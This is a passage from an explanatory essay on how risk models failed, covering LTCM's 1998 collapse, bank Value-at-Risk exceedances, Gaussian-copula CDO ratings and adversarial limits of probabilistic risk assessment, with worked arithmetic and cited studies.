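A profit of 1.4% is small, so the fund borrows to increase the return on its own money. A lender that holds the older bonds as security might advance 98% of their price, so the fund puts in only $20 million. The profit is then 70% of that amount. But if the gap first widens to 0.25 points, the fund loses $21 million, more than it put in, even though the trade would still have been profitable in the end. LTCM kept extra capital for such moves. MacKenzie describes one of its more complicated trades, a $5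 billion position that tied up only $100 to $125 million and earned $35 million within eight months.

### LTCM at the start of 1998

At the end of 1997, LTCM returned about $2.7 billion to its investors but kept its positions about the same size. Three official accounts from 1999 give different figures for its remaining capital: *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management*, by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets; *Long-Term Capital Management*, by GAO, Congress's audit agency; and *Systemic Risk And The Long-Term Capital Management Rescue*, by the Congressional Research Service.

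| | President's Working Group | GAO | Congressional Research Service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital | $4.8 billion (1 January) | $4.67 billion (31 December) | about $3.5 billion (spring) |
| Assets | over $125 billion (31 August) | not given | about $100 billion |
| Leverage | more than 25 to 1 | 28 to 1 | about 30 to 1 |
| Transactions | over 60,000 | over 20,000 | not given |

The first two estimates mostly agree on the dollar amounts. GAO also uses the $4.8 billion figure elsewhere, and its ratio implies assets of about $130 billion. The third estimate of capital looks too low, since LTCM still had $4.1 billion at the end of July. The ratio of 25 to 1 is the fund's assets in late August divided by its capital in January. By late August the fund had only $2.3 billion in capital left, so its ratio was then more than 54 to 1.

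Other financial firms were also highly leveraged. Goldman Sachs had a leverage ratio of 34 to 1, though the Securities and Exchange Commission told GAO that securities firms' assets were less volatile, and these firms also had other sources of income.

### A loss of $550 million in a day

LTCM's model put the volatility of its capital, the standard deviation of its yearly return, at 14.5%, according to MacKenzie. With 252 trading days in a year and $4.8 billion of capital, the standard deviation of one day's profit or loss is:

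$4.8 billion × 0.145 / √252 = $44 million

On a bell curve, this gives a one-day VaR of about $100 million.

On 17 August 1998 Russia defaulted on its rouble debt and devalued its currency. Investors around the world sold assets that were risky or hard to trade and bought the safest government bonds. LTCM had done the opposite in many of its trades. On 21 August it lost $550 million, the largest one-day loss in GAO's chronology and more than 12 standard deviations under the model. It lost $1.8 billion in August, or 44% of its capital, and another $500 million on 21 September. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York then brought together fourteen banks and securities firms, which put in $3.6 billion and took 90% of the fund, leaving the original investors with a share worth about $400 million.

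The 14.5% figure may be lower than what the model would have shown in 1998, because the fund had just returned more than a third of its capital without cutting its positions. If the figure applied to the earlier capital of $7.5 billion, the daily standard deviation was about $69 million. A one-day loss of $550 million would then be 8 standard deviations, which would be expected about once in several trillion years under a normal distribution.

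### Calm years and low correlations

Jorion (1999), in *Risk Management Lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, concluded that LTCM had severely underestimated its risk because it relied on a short history and concentrated its risks. That history was also calm. By Stulz's figures, the fund's worst monthly loss before 1998 was 2.9%, and its loss in August 1998 was 15 times as large.

Over the five years of data that LTCM used, the correlations between its positions were typically 0.1 or less. The partners suspected that they might rise and assumed about 0.3. During the crisis they reached about 0.7. For n positions that each have a standard deviation of s and a correlation of ρ with all the others, the total is:

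σ = s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

MacKenzie lists thirteen major positions. If each had the same standard deviation, s, the fund's overall standard deviation would be 5.3s at a correlation of 0.1, 7.7s at 0.3 and 11.1s at 0.7. The jump in correlations from the assumed 0.3 to 0.7 would therefore have raised the fund's risk by 43%. That increase cannot account for the August loss, which was about 10 times the modelled monthly standard deviation and is still about 7 times after correcting for the higher correlations. The individual positions must also have moved much further than they had in calm years, and the President's Working Group found that they did.

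The Working Group attributed the correlations to LTCM using only a few strategies across many countries. It was betting nearly everywhere that the gap between risky and safe assets would narrow.

### Too large to sell

Some of LTCM's futures positions made up more than 5% of all outstanding contracts, and a few made up well over 10%. LTCM could not sell these quickly without moving the price against itself, and other traders soon knew that it might have to.

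On 2 September Meriwether wrote to investors about the August losses, and the letter was on the internet within minutes. LTCM owned some hurricane bonds, which pass insurers' storm losses on to investors. The price of these bonds fell by 20% that day, although hurricanes had not become any more likely.

LTCM's trading partners also had a reason to value its positions pessimistically, because lower valuations forced LTCM to hand over more collateral before any bankruptcy. By MacKenzie's account, these valuations cost the fund about $1 billion on its stock-market options alone, nearly half of its September losses.

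### The imitators

LTCM's success had attracted imitators at banks and other hedge funds. Some worked out its trades, and others found the same ones independently. MacKenzie calls these overlapping positions, held by many owners, a "superportfolio". In July 1998 Salomon Brothers, Meriwether's former employer, closed its American bond arbitrage desk and quickly sold what it held, which lowered the value of the other owners' positions. After the Russian default, other owners had to sell as well. LTCM's partners had instead expected traders to buy as the gaps widened.

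A rush to safety would have hurt LTCM even without imitators, so the two explanations are hard to separate. To separate them, MacKenzie compares swap spreads in several countries. A swap is a contract to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, and the swap spread is the gap between its fixed rate and the yield on a similar government bond. Fear of bank failures should widen this spread everywhere, whereas forced selling by LTCM's imitators should widen it most where they had bet that it would narrow. The figures below are averages in hundredths of a percentage point.

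| | LTCM's bet on the spread | June–July 1998 | September 1998 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | narrower | 52 | 92 | 40 |
| United States | narrower | 41 | 64 | 23 |
| Japan | neutral | 34 | 41 | 7 |
| France | wider | 17 | 23 | 6 |

The pattern fits forced selling well. MacKenzie found data for nine of the thirteen major positions, and all nine fit. The prices came from JWM Partners, LTCM's successor fund, which had some interest in an explanation that put part of the blame on others. MacKenzie also points out that JWM roughly broke even in September 2001, when the attacks in New York and Washington set off another rush to safe assets but far less money was in these trades. But JWM had also borrowed less than LTCM, so its survival is weaker evidence about imitators than the swap spreads are.

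### Choosing and checking with the same matrix

A covariance matrix records how much each position varies and how each pair of positions varies together. A fund can use the matrix to measure risk, as in the VaR calculation above, and to choose trades, by searching for the mix of positions with the highest expected profit at a given level of risk. Jorion argued that using the same matrix for both inevitably biases the risk measurement.

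Suppose a fund is considering 100 trades. All have the same expected profit and a true standard deviation of $1 million a month, but the fund has to estimate each standard deviation from twelve monthly returns. The estimates will be about right on average, but each will typically be about 20% too high or too low. The fund picks the ten trades that look safest, which are the ones whose risk it has underestimated most. Their estimates average about $650,000, so their true risk is over 50% higher than the fund believes.

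Checking the finished portfolio against the matrix used to build it will not reveal this. TEPCO's design wave likewise passed a check against the historical record because the earthquakes used to calculate it came from that record.

Matched trades are especially sensitive to such errors. If two bonds each have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.99, the difference between them has a standard deviation of √(2 × 0.01), or 0.14. If the correlation is really 0.95, that standard deviation is 0.32, so a small error in the correlation more than doubles the risk. A fund will also want to make such a trade on a huge scale because its risk looks so small.

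Jorion added that this method draws a fund towards trades, such as selling options, that look like arbitrage in recent data but are bets against extreme events. LTCM sold options on stock-market indices. In 1997 the price of five-year options on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, implied volatility of at least 20% a year, while the index's actual volatility had been only 10 to 13% for several years. Based on that record, selling the options looked profitable. By September 1998 implied volatility averaged 30%.

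MacKenzie thinks critics exaggerate the role of models. LTCM could find many of its trades without sophisticated mathematics, and the partners used their own judgement to raise the model's volatilities and correlations. This probably limits how much of the disaster the covariance matrix can explain. But raising every volatility by a similar proportion leaves the ranking of the trades unchanged, so the fund would still choose those whose risk it had underestimated most.

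### Endogenous risk

A longer history would have helped with the calm years, but it still would not have included the funds that imitated LTCM. In *Endogenous Risk*, Danielsson and Shin (2002) define endogenous risk as the risk from shocks that a system itself generates and amplifies. They argue that most risk models treat markets like roulette, where the players' bets don't affect the wheel, rather than like poker, where the result depends on what the other players do. They compare the 1998 crisis to the Millennium Bridge, where people steadying themselves made the deck sway more.

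A simplified example shows how losses can cause further losses. Suppose a group of similar funds holds $100 billion of assets on $4 billion of capital, and their lenders allow at most $25 of assets for each $1 of capital. If prices fall by 1%, the funds lose $1 billion. Their remaining $3 billion of capital supports only $75 billion of assets, so they must sell $24 billion of the $99 billion they now hold. Those sales lower the price of what they still hold, which causes another loss and more sales.

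After an initial fall of 1%, the outcome depends on how far the selling moves prices. If sales of $24 billion lower prices by 0.5%, each round is smaller than the last and the funds lose about $1.6 billion in all. If the same sales lower prices by 2%, the funds lose about $3.9 billion, almost everything they had. Data from years in which nobody had to sell would include many falls of 1% but no sign of the losses they could lead to.

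VaR can itself contribute to the selling. *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2007) describes the argument that rising volatility pushes banks over their VaR limits, so they sell into a falling market and make it fall further. MacKenzie suggests that new rules for banks strengthened this effect in 1998, though he notes that Jorion disputes it. In the model in *Endogenous and Systemic Risk* (Danielsson, Shin and Zigrand, 2010), perceived risk affects traders' actions, which determine the actual risk.

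Danielsson and Shin write that, under the right conditions, a collapse like that of 1998 is a near certainty. This was harder to see in the spring of 1998, when nobody knew how much money was in the same trades or how far prices would move when it left. Their advice that stress tests should include how other people will react to the shock is more useful. LTCM had tested its portfolio against a stock-market crash, an Italian default, a Chinese devaluation and the failure of Europe's monetary union, but it expected other traders' reactions to limit its losses.

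### Was the risk mismeasured?

Stulz argues that a large loss does not by itself show that anyone mismeasured the risk. Suppose LTCM's managers knew that a year's trading had a 99% chance of earning 25% and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The expected return is 24.05%, and a reasonable investor might accept the gamble. If the loss happened, the risk measurement would still have been perfect. Had the true chance of the loss been 25%, the expected return would have been only 1.25% and the trades a terrible idea. The managers would have seen the same loss in both cases, so he concludes that the loss cannot show which probability was right. Jorion (2009), in *Risk Management Lessons from the Credit Crisis*, also accepts that flawless risk management does not rule out big losses.

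The principle is sound, but "nothing" is too strong. The loss is 25 times as likely if its yearly chance is 25% rather than 1%. The four good years from 1994 to 1997 favour the 1% figure, but only by a factor of about 3. Together, the loss and the good years favour the 25% figure by about 8 to 1. Someone who had thought the 25% figure had a 10% chance of being right should now put that chance at nearly 50%.

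LTCM told investors to expect a loss of more than 20% in one year out of 50. A bell curve gives roughly that frequency for a fund with an average return of 20% and a volatility of 20%, the level of risk LTCM had told them to expect. LTCM lost 92% between January and its rescue. On the same curve, a loss that large would happen about once in 85 million years, so this one loss is enough to reject the curve.

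The partners could fairly answer that nobody trusts a bell curve for losses that extreme, which is why they also ran stress tests. But the size of the loss is not the only evidence that LTCM mismeasured its risk. Correlations were more than twice what the fund had assumed, and it could not sell its positions at anything like market prices. The President's Working Group concluded that LTCM's models had underestimated both the risk and the effect of the fund's own positions on markets.

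Stulz reasonably treats LTCM's return of $2.7 billion to investors in 1997 as a business decision about how much risk to accept, but the partners relied on their risk figures when they made it. If LTCM had kept that money and then lost as much as it did, it would have had about $3.1 billion left in late September 1998 instead of $400 million.

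## Value-at-Risk and the Gaussian copula, 2007 to 2008

Banks kept using Value-at-Risk after LTCM's collapse. By 2007 it was their main measure of trading risk, and regulators used it to set how much capital banks had to hold. A bank should lose more than its one-day 99% VaR on two or three trading days a year. As the American mortgage market failed, some banks exceeded that loss on at least ten times as many days. Much larger losses came from securities built out of mortgages, many of which the rating agencies had judged almost perfectly safe with the help of a formula called the Gaussian copula.

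### Too few bad days, then too many

Banks test VaR by counting exceedances, days when they lose more than the model's figure. Northstar Risk's *VaR Exceedances at Large Financial Institutions* (2015) collected the counts banks reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission. Some banks used a 95% VaR, which their losses should exceed on about 13 days a year.

| Bank | VaR level | Expected per year | 2007 | 2008 |
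|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Suisse | 99% | 2–3 | 9 | 25 |
| Bank of America | 99% | 2–3 | 14 | 2 |
| JPMorgan Chase | 99% | 2–3 | 8 | 3 |
| Bear Stearns | 95% | 13 | 27 | not given |
| Morgan Stanley | 95% | 13 | 15 | 18 |
| Goldman Sachs | 95% | 13 | 10 | 13 |
| Lehman Brothers | 95% | 13 | 4 | not given |

The Swiss bank UBS did worse than any of these, reporting 29 exceedances of its 99% value-at-risk in 2007 and 50 in 2008. The trade magazine Risk noted in *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* that the first 16 were the bank's first since 1998.

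In the calm years from 2002 to 2006, seven of these firms should have had about 141 exceedances in total but reported 12. Northstar Risk, which sells risk software, suggests that a bank may prefer to overstate its VaR because too many exceedances would require it to hold more capital. Another reason is that banks counted fees and commissions in their daily results, which made losses rarer, but left them out of VaR. Neither reason explains why the same models later understated the risk so badly.

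O'Brien and Szerszen (2014) used confidential daily figures from five large American banks in *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk*. During the crisis, losses exceeded the 99% VaR on 2.7 to 4% of days at three of the banks, and on 5% and 10% of days at the other two. Yet over the whole period, including the calm years, the rate at four of the five was not significantly different from the expected 1%. A bank could therefore have had roughly the right number of exceedances over several years even if almost all of them fell in the crisis, many in quick succession.

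The models reacted slowly because they used one to five years of past market data, about three on average. In the summer of 2007, nearly all of that data came from quiet markets. O'Brien and Szerszen also tried a model that gives more weight to recent volatility. It still had too many exceedances in the crisis, but it had fewer than the banks' own models, and its exceedances did not cluster.

Lehman Brothers had only four exceedances in 2007 and went bankrupt the next year. A firm can have few exceedances and still take risks it can't afford, because the count tests only the model. If a firm doubles all its positions, its losses and its VaR both double, so the number of exceedances should stay the same.

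### Twenty-five standard deviations

In August 2007 David Viniar, Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer, explained a 27% loss since January in one of the bank's hedge funds by saying they had seen "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". He was talking about the fund, not the bank's own trading, where losses exceeded Value-at-Risk on slightly fewer days than expected that year.

Some commentators took this to mean an event that happens once in 100,000 years. Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how often a bell curve would really produce such a loss:

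| Daily loss, in standard deviations | Expected once in |
|---|---|
| 3 | 3 years |
| 5 | 14,000 years |
| 7 | 3.1 billion years |
| 25 | 1.3 × 10^135 years |

Nobody can be that unlucky. A loss of this size is evidence against the model that calls it impossible, and Bayes' rule shows how strong the evidence is:

P(wrong | loss) / P(right | loss) = [P(loss | wrong) / P(loss | right)] × [P(wrong) / P(right)]

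Suppose a risk manager initially gives the model only a 1-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and that even if it is wrong, such a loss happens on only one day in a million. Under the bell curve, the chance of the loss on a given day is about 3 × 10^−138. After one such day, the odds are about 3 × 10^125 to 1 that the model is wrong. Nassim Taleb makes the same argument in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) about LTCM's partners, at least two of whom called their losses a "10 sigma" event. He compares it to measuring a table with a ruler you don't trust, where you may learn more about the ruler than the table.

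Markets are known to have fat tails, meaning that extreme days are more common than on a bell curve. This could explain one loss of 25 standard deviations, but probably not several days of them in a row, as Viniar described. On one standard fat-tailed curve, Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a loss that large comes about once in 300 years, which is rare but believable. Dowd and colleagues therefore seem too quick to dismiss fat tails in a footnote, on the grounds that a probability 10^100 times larger would still be negligible. But if the days were independent, even this curve would produce two such losses in succession only about once in 20 million years. The likelier explanation is that the fund's volatility had jumped and its model was still using the old figure, which was also the main fault in the banks' VaR.

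### Turning risky loans into AAA bonds

VaR estimated what banks might lose in a day's trading. For securities they meant to hold for years, many investors relied on credit ratings instead. The fastest-growing of these securities was the collateralised debt obligation (CDO), a set of bonds that share the payments from a pool of loans or other debts. The bonds come in layers called tranches. The junior tranche takes the first losses, and the senior tranche loses money only after the tranches below it are wiped out.

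*The Economics of Structured Finance* (Coval, Jurek and Stafford, 2008) illustrates this with two $1 loans, each with a 10% chance of paying nothing. A bank pools them and sells two $1 tranches. The junior tranche fails if either loan does, and the senior tranche fails only if both do. If the loans are independent, the junior tranche has a 19% chance of failing and the senior tranche 1%. With a third loan and a third tranche, the most senior tranche's chance of failing falls to 0.1%.

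This is the same arithmetic as for a reactor's shutdown channels, and common-cause failure invalidates it in both cases. If a recession makes all the loans default together, the senior tranche is no safer than a single loan.

Investors bought huge amounts of these securities. About 60% of structured products had the top rating, AAA, compared with less than 1% of corporate bonds. The accuracy of the structured products' ratings depended on how likely the underlying loans were to default together.

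### The one-factor Gaussian copula

The Gaussian copula was the standard way to estimate this. In the simplest version, which Wojtowicz (2012), in *CDOs and the Financial Crisis*, sets out, each borrower i has a score:

Vᵢ = √ρ Y + √(1 − ρ) Xᵢ

Y is a factor all borrowers share, such as the state of the economy, and Xᵢ is the borrower's own luck. Both are random draws from a standard bell curve. The correlation ρ (rho) sets how much the shared factor matters. A borrower defaults if the score falls below Φ⁻¹(p). Here p is the borrower's overall probability of default, and Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve is below x.

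In a very large pool, the borrowers' own luck averages out. The share that default, D, then depends only on Y:

D = Φ( (Φ⁻¹(p) − √ρ Y) / √(1 − ρ) )

Suppose each borrower has a 5% chance of default, so Φ⁻¹(p) is −1.645. In the worst 1 in 1,000 cases, Y is −3.09 or lower. With Y at −3.09, the default rate at correlations of 0.05 and 0.30 is:

Φ( (−1.645 + 0.224 × 3.09) / 0.975 ) = Φ(−0.98) = 16%

Φ( (−1.645 + 0.548 × 3.09) / 0.837 ) = Φ(0.06) = 52%

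Suppose the average default rate is 5%, and a senior tranche starts to lose money when 20% of the borrowers default. The chance of this is about 1 in 9,000 if the correlation is 0.05 and about 1 in 23 if it is 0.30.

Nobody can observe ρ directly, so for CDOs of corporate debt, traders ran the formula backwards to find the correlation that matched market prices. *Credit Models and the Crisis* (Brigo, Pallavicini and Torresetti, 2009) points out that this reduced the correlations among the 7,750 pairs of companies in a standard pool of 125 to a single number. Different tranches of the same pool still needed different values, which could not happen if the model were right. The version most banks used occasionally implied negative losses, as if defaults had been reversed.

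The rating agencies had even less data on mortgage securities, so the correlations they used were largely a matter of judgement. In 2001 Standard & Poor's introduced a model that used a correlation of 0.3 between two securities backed by the same type of mortgage. It used the same figure for two companies in the same industry, according to MacKenzie and Spears (2014), in *A device for being able to book P&L*.

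The formula suggests that 0.3 was much too low. A mortgage-backed security is usually a tranche of a pool of thousands of home loans, so whether the tranche fails depends almost entirely on the shared factor. If two pools depend on the same factor, such as national house prices, similar tranches of both will nearly always fail together. Regional differences would weaken the link, but Coval and colleagues note that the pools often contained mortgages from similar places and years.

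### Pooling the tranches again

The middle layers of a CDO, called mezzanine tranches, carry more risk than the senior tranche. Issuers pooled mezzanine tranches from many deals and divided the new pool into tranches, most of which again received high ratings. The result is called a CDO-squared.

Coval and colleagues simulated how errors grow in this process. They started with 40 pools of 100 bonds, in which each bond had a 5% chance of defaulting within five years and would repay half its value if it did. In each pool, the junior tranche absorbed losses of up to 6%, the mezzanine tranche the next 6%, and the senior tranche everything beyond that. The senior tranches received AAA ratings, and the mezzanine tranches received BBB−, the lowest investment-grade rating. The researchers then pooled the 40 mezzanine tranches and divided that pool into new tranches. The new senior and mezzanine tranches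 both received AAA ratings.

They next raised the bonds' default probability from 5% to 7.5% and left everything else unchanged. The new mezzanine tranche fell from AAA to BBB−. At 10%, it lost half its expected value and fell below the lowest rating. The original senior tranches' expected payoff fell by only 0.01% even at 10%, although their rating slipped to A+.

A mezzanine tranche is sensitive to defaults because it is thin. In this simulation, it is untouched by losses of 6% and worthless at 12%, so a fairly small rise in defaults can wipe it out. A pool made entirely of such tranches can therefore lose value suddenly once defaults pass a certain level. The simulation also understated the risk because it assumed that defaults in different pools were unrelated. If house prices fall across the country, many of the mezzanine tranches will start taking losses at the same time.

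A CDO backed by mortgage securities was in effect a CDO-squared, since most of those securities were already tranches. Between 1998 and 2006, the share of CDOs backed by other structured securities rose from 2.6% to 55%. Lending to subprime borrowers, those with weak credit records, had grown large only since the 1990s, so the default records covered years of almost continuously rising house prices and one fairly mild recession. The models had not been validated for a national fall in prices. In March 2007 an investment firm discovered that the rating agency Fitch used a model in which house prices always rose.

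An AAA rating from Standard & Poor's was supposed to mean a default probability of no more than 0.36% over ten years. Moody's equivalent, Aaa, meant an expected loss of no more than 0.0055% over the same period. In 2007 alone, Moody's downgraded 14% of the tranches of asset-backed CDOs that it had originally rated Aaa. Of 30 tranches that Merrill Lynch sold that year, 27 fell from the top rating to junk.

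A downgrade is not a default, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 0.36%. But CDOs of mortgage and similar securities did cause losses, which MacKenzie and Spears put at $34 billion for Citigroup, $33 billion for the insurer AIG, $26 billion for Merrill Lynch and $22 billion for UBS. The Swiss Federal Banking Commission's *Subprime Crisis* (2008) found that UBS did not recognise major risks until the crisis was unfolding.

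### Aaa for eight months

The worst mismatch between a rating and its outcome may have involved a different product, the constant-proportion debt obligation (CPDO), first sold in 2006. The fund behind it kept investors' cash as security and sold insurance against defaults by large companies, covering up to 15 times as much debt as it had cash. The yearly price of this insurance is called a spread. If spreads rose, the fund lost money on the insurance it had already sold, and it sold more to recover the loss. This would work if spreads soon returned to normal, as they usually had. If the fund's value fell to about a tenth of the original investment, it closed and the investors took the loss.

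Standard & Poor's rated the first of these notes AAA, although they paid two percentage points more than the rate at which banks lent to one another. In March 2007 Moody's gave its top rating to a CPDO arranged by UBS that insured only the debt of financial companies. That rating required a modelled chance of default within a year below 1 in 250,000 (Gordy and Willemann, 2010, *Constant Proportion Debt Obligations*). The notes defaulted that November. Since at least 1920, no corporate bond rated Aaa by Moody's had defaulted within two years.

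Gordy and Willemann reran the rating agencies' models from 20 March 2007, when the average spread on a standard basket of companies was 0.32 percentage points. In 10 million simulations of the following year with the Standard & Poor's model, the spread never rose above 1.02 points. The actual spread reached 1.45 points after eleven months. In 20 million simulations with Moody's model, spreads for the three rating grades they tested never all reached their actual November levels at the same time.

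Gordy and Willemann accept that it is debatable whether a model built in 2006 could have included the crisis of 2008, but they point out that spreads in late 2007 were only about as high as in 2002. Even in the quiet years between 2004 and mid-2007, the variance of daily changes in the spread was nearly twice what the Standard & Poor's model assumed.

Other agencies had also objected in time. DBRS, a smaller agency, found that reasonable models could justify BBB as easily as AAA. Fitch concluded that the first notes did not deserve even an AA. The Financial Times later reported that Moody's had found a programming error in its model in early 2007, that correcting it would have lowered some ratings by up to four notches, and that Moody's had made other changes that offset the correction. Gordy and Willemann tested several plausible versions of those changes, and the spreads of November 2007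 remained practically impossible under all of them.

### Did a formula kill Wall Street?

A 2009 article in Wired magazine called the Gaussian copula "the formula that killed Wall Street". Brigo and colleagues replied that specialists had known its faults for years. They had published many of these faults in 2006, the year Merrill Lynch hosted a London conference called "Life after Copulas". Their own alternative models, fitted to market prices at the time, already gave a noticeable chance that large groups of companies would default together.

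Specialists kept using the Gaussian copula even though they knew it had flaws, because their banks were organised around it. MacKenzie and Spears interviewed people who built models with it, including several before the crisis. Of the five who gave an opinion in those early interviews, four were critical of the formula, and two of those four had made important contributions to it.

The Gaussian copula stayed in use mainly because of how traders were paid. A CDO trade might last ten years, but traders wanted the expected profit to count towards that year's bonus. Accountants allowed this only if the trade was valued with a model they recognised, which meant the one everybody else used. Risk controllers also used it to check whether traders had protected themselves against price changes. One modeller explained that trades based on a better model would look wrong by the standard one and could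 lose money for years, because everyone else would still be using the standard model to set prices.

These interviews mostly concern CDOs of corporate debt, on which a bank might lose $1 billion and survive. The losses that threatened banks' survival came from mortgage CDOs, which many firms did little to model themselves. When MacKenzie asked a senior manager at a firm that ran mortgage CDOs which correlation model it had used, the manager looked at him blankly, because the firm had relied on the rating agencies.

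Issuers could download the agencies' software and test a deal before submitting it. Two interviewees described using optimisation programs to find the highest-yielding pools that would still produce large AAA tranches. A high yield usually means investors see a high risk, so the issuers were in effect looking for securities whose risk the agencies had underestimated. Demand from CDOs also drove away the traditional buyers of mezzanine mortgage securities, who had checked the underlying loans carefully. Using the model thus helped make its assumptions false, another example of endogenous risk.

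The agencies did not always follow their own models either. Griffin and Tang (2009), in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, studied 916 CDOs from 1997 to 2007 with data from one of the three big agencies. On average, the AAA-rated share of each CDO was 12.1 percentage points larger than the agency's model implied. The gap was largest where the model implied the smallest AAA shares. In the lowest fifth of CDOs by modelled share, the model implied 43% and the agency gave 69%. CDOs with larger gaps were later downgraded more. Until April 2007, the agency also applied its AA standard for default risk, instead of its AAA standard, to more than nine in ten AAA tranches. Griffin and Tang estimate that without these two departures, the tranches would have averaged BBB.

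This is strong evidence that judgement made the ratings worse, at least at that agency. The model may also have been at fault, since its inputs could still have been badly wrong. Brigo and colleagues stress how poor some of the mortgage data were. In one large pool, the offering documents listed more than 2% of the properties as of unknown type.

The formula was probably less to blame than its inputs. With a correlation close to 1 between similar mezzanine tranches, the same Gaussian copula would have shown that pooling them again gave almost no protection. With a default rate that allowed for falling house prices, it would have predicted large losses on the new AAA tranches. A formula with fatter tails would have helped somewhat, but not with a default rate from years when house prices nearly always rose.

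### Expected shortfall and stress tests

One common proposal after the crisis was to replace VaR with expected shortfall, the average loss on the days when losses exceed VaR:

ES = E[ L | L > VaR ]

Here L is the day's loss and E means the average. The firm in Stulz's example has a VaR of $100 million but an expected shortfall of $10 billion.

The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank regulation, chose to replace VaR at 99% with expected shortfall at 97.5% in its capital rules for trading. If losses follow a bell curve, the change makes almost no difference, since expected shortfall is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR is 2.33. The change raises the risk figure when the tail is fatter than a bell curve's, but only if the data or the model include that fatter tail.

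That condition is hard to meet. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated expected shortfall from the past results of the banks they studied, using a method designed for extreme losses. The estimates were fairly accurate before the crisis, but during the crisis they understated the average size of the exceedances. Expected shortfall also needs more data than VaR for the same accuracy, because it depends on the size of the rarest losses.

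Models that adjust quickly have limits too. When markets fell in March 2020 at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, banks again had many VaR exceedances. The Federal Reserve (2021) found that many prices and rates were more volatile than in 2008, and that other VaR models would have had a similar number of exceedances. A fast-adjusting model is most useful when volatility stays high for months, as it did from 2007, but it can do little about the first few days of a sudden shock.

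Countries have adopted the Basel change at different speeds, and American regulators still count VaR exceedances. Global Trading's *JP Morgan slapped with capital penalty* reports that the Federal Reserve raised the multiplier for JPMorgan's market-risk capital requirement to 3.5 after the bank's third successive cluster of exceedances.

Regulators also came to rely much more on stress tests, which don't require anyone to estimate how likely a disaster is. In 2006 a bank could have calculated what a 20% fall in national house prices would do to its AAA tranches without deciding whether such a fall was plausible. But as Northstar Risk points out, nobody can check a stress test against daily results the way they can check VaR. A bank that chooses too mild a scenario may not find out until something worse happens.

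## When someone searches for the gap in the model

Some issuers ran mortgage deals through the rating agencies' software until one came out well, which could expose the software's errors without any bad luck. A model that copes with storms and metal fatigue can give very little protection against a deliberate search for its mistakes, whether by an outsider, a computer program or the analyst who built it.

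### One situation in a million

If a model is wrong about one situation in a million and situations arise at random, the error comes up about once in a million trials. A thousand random tests have a 0.1% chance of revealing it, and even a million tests would miss it 37% of the time.

Someone who can recognise the error can search for it instead of waiting for it to occur. Suppose 20 yes-or-no choices define each situation, which gives 2^20, or about a million, combinations. Checking them one by one takes about half a million checks on average. If the searcher can tell after each choice whether it brought the system closer to failure, they need only about 20 steps. They can then return to the same situation whenever they like, so the chance of meeting the error rises from one in a million to certainty.

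### Attackers who do research

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adapted probabilistic risk assessment from nuclear power to terrorism. It used the formula:

Risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, objected that the first two factors depend on what the attackers know, which the defender may not. They illustrated the problem with invented records of two types of attack:

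| | Type A succeeded | Type B succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

A defender who sees only the top row would strengthen defences against type A. But elite and ordinary attackers both succeed more often with type B. Type A looks more dangerous only because elite attackers have mostly chosen it. If stronger defences push everyone towards type B, each group's success rate roughly doubles.

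In another example, an attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of working and plan B has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can protect heavily against one plan, which cuts the deaths from it to 100,000, or lightly against both, which cuts the deaths from either to 200,000. A defender using a conventional assessment would expect plan B and protect heavily against it.

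Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, and switches to A if it won't. Protecting against B alone then saves 540,000 lives on average, and protecting lightly against both saves 576,000. The expected deaths depend on how much the attacker can learn:

| Defence | Attacker can't research either plan | Attacker can research B | Attacker can research both |
|---|---|---|---|
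| Heavy, against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light, against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

(The last column assumes that the attacker prefers A when both plans would work.)

Brown and Cox also suggest that giving attackers better information can reduce the threat, because attackers then call off attacks that would have failed. Their own numbers do not support this. An uninformed attacker always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time, while one who can research both plans attacks only 72% of the time but always succeeds, so better information makes a successful attack more likely.

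Publishing a risk assessment can also change the risk, because attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to it. If experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, an attacker who reads the list may skip the top two, which the defender has probably prepared for, and the bottom two, which look too hard. The third attack then becomes the most likely.

Barry Ezell, whose work Brown and Cox had criticised, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples did not show that other methods would scale up. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they lack, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. The first answer is convincing. The second defends their criticism of the formula but leaves open Ezell's practical question of whether the alternatives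 work on real problems.

Game theorists reply differently, treating the probability of an attack as a result of the calculation instead of an input. GIT Sicherheit's *Advances in Terrorism Risk Analysis* lists a contribution to the same debate by John Hall, *The Elephant in the Room Is Called Game Theory*. In this approach, the analyst writes down what each side wants, what it can do and what it may learn, then works out the attacker's best choice against each defence. Brown and Cox accept that this can be done, and their second example is a small game of this kind.

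When the defender does not know what the attacker can find out, the paper recommends robust optimisation, which means choosing the defence whose worst case is least bad. Here, that defence is light protection against both plans. It leads to 60,000 more expected deaths than the alternative if the attacker knows nothing, but 198,000 fewer if the attacker can research everything. The calculation covers only plans A and B, so it leaves out an attacker who thinks of a plan C, just as TEPCO's design basis left out a tsunami from an unlisted earthquake.

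### Proofs that rested on assumptions

Cryptographers try to prove that no attacker with stated abilities can break a system, whatever method the attacker uses, so that they don't have to list attacks. Such a proof can still fail to protect people if its model leaves out part of the system or if it depends on an unproved assumption that turns out to be false.

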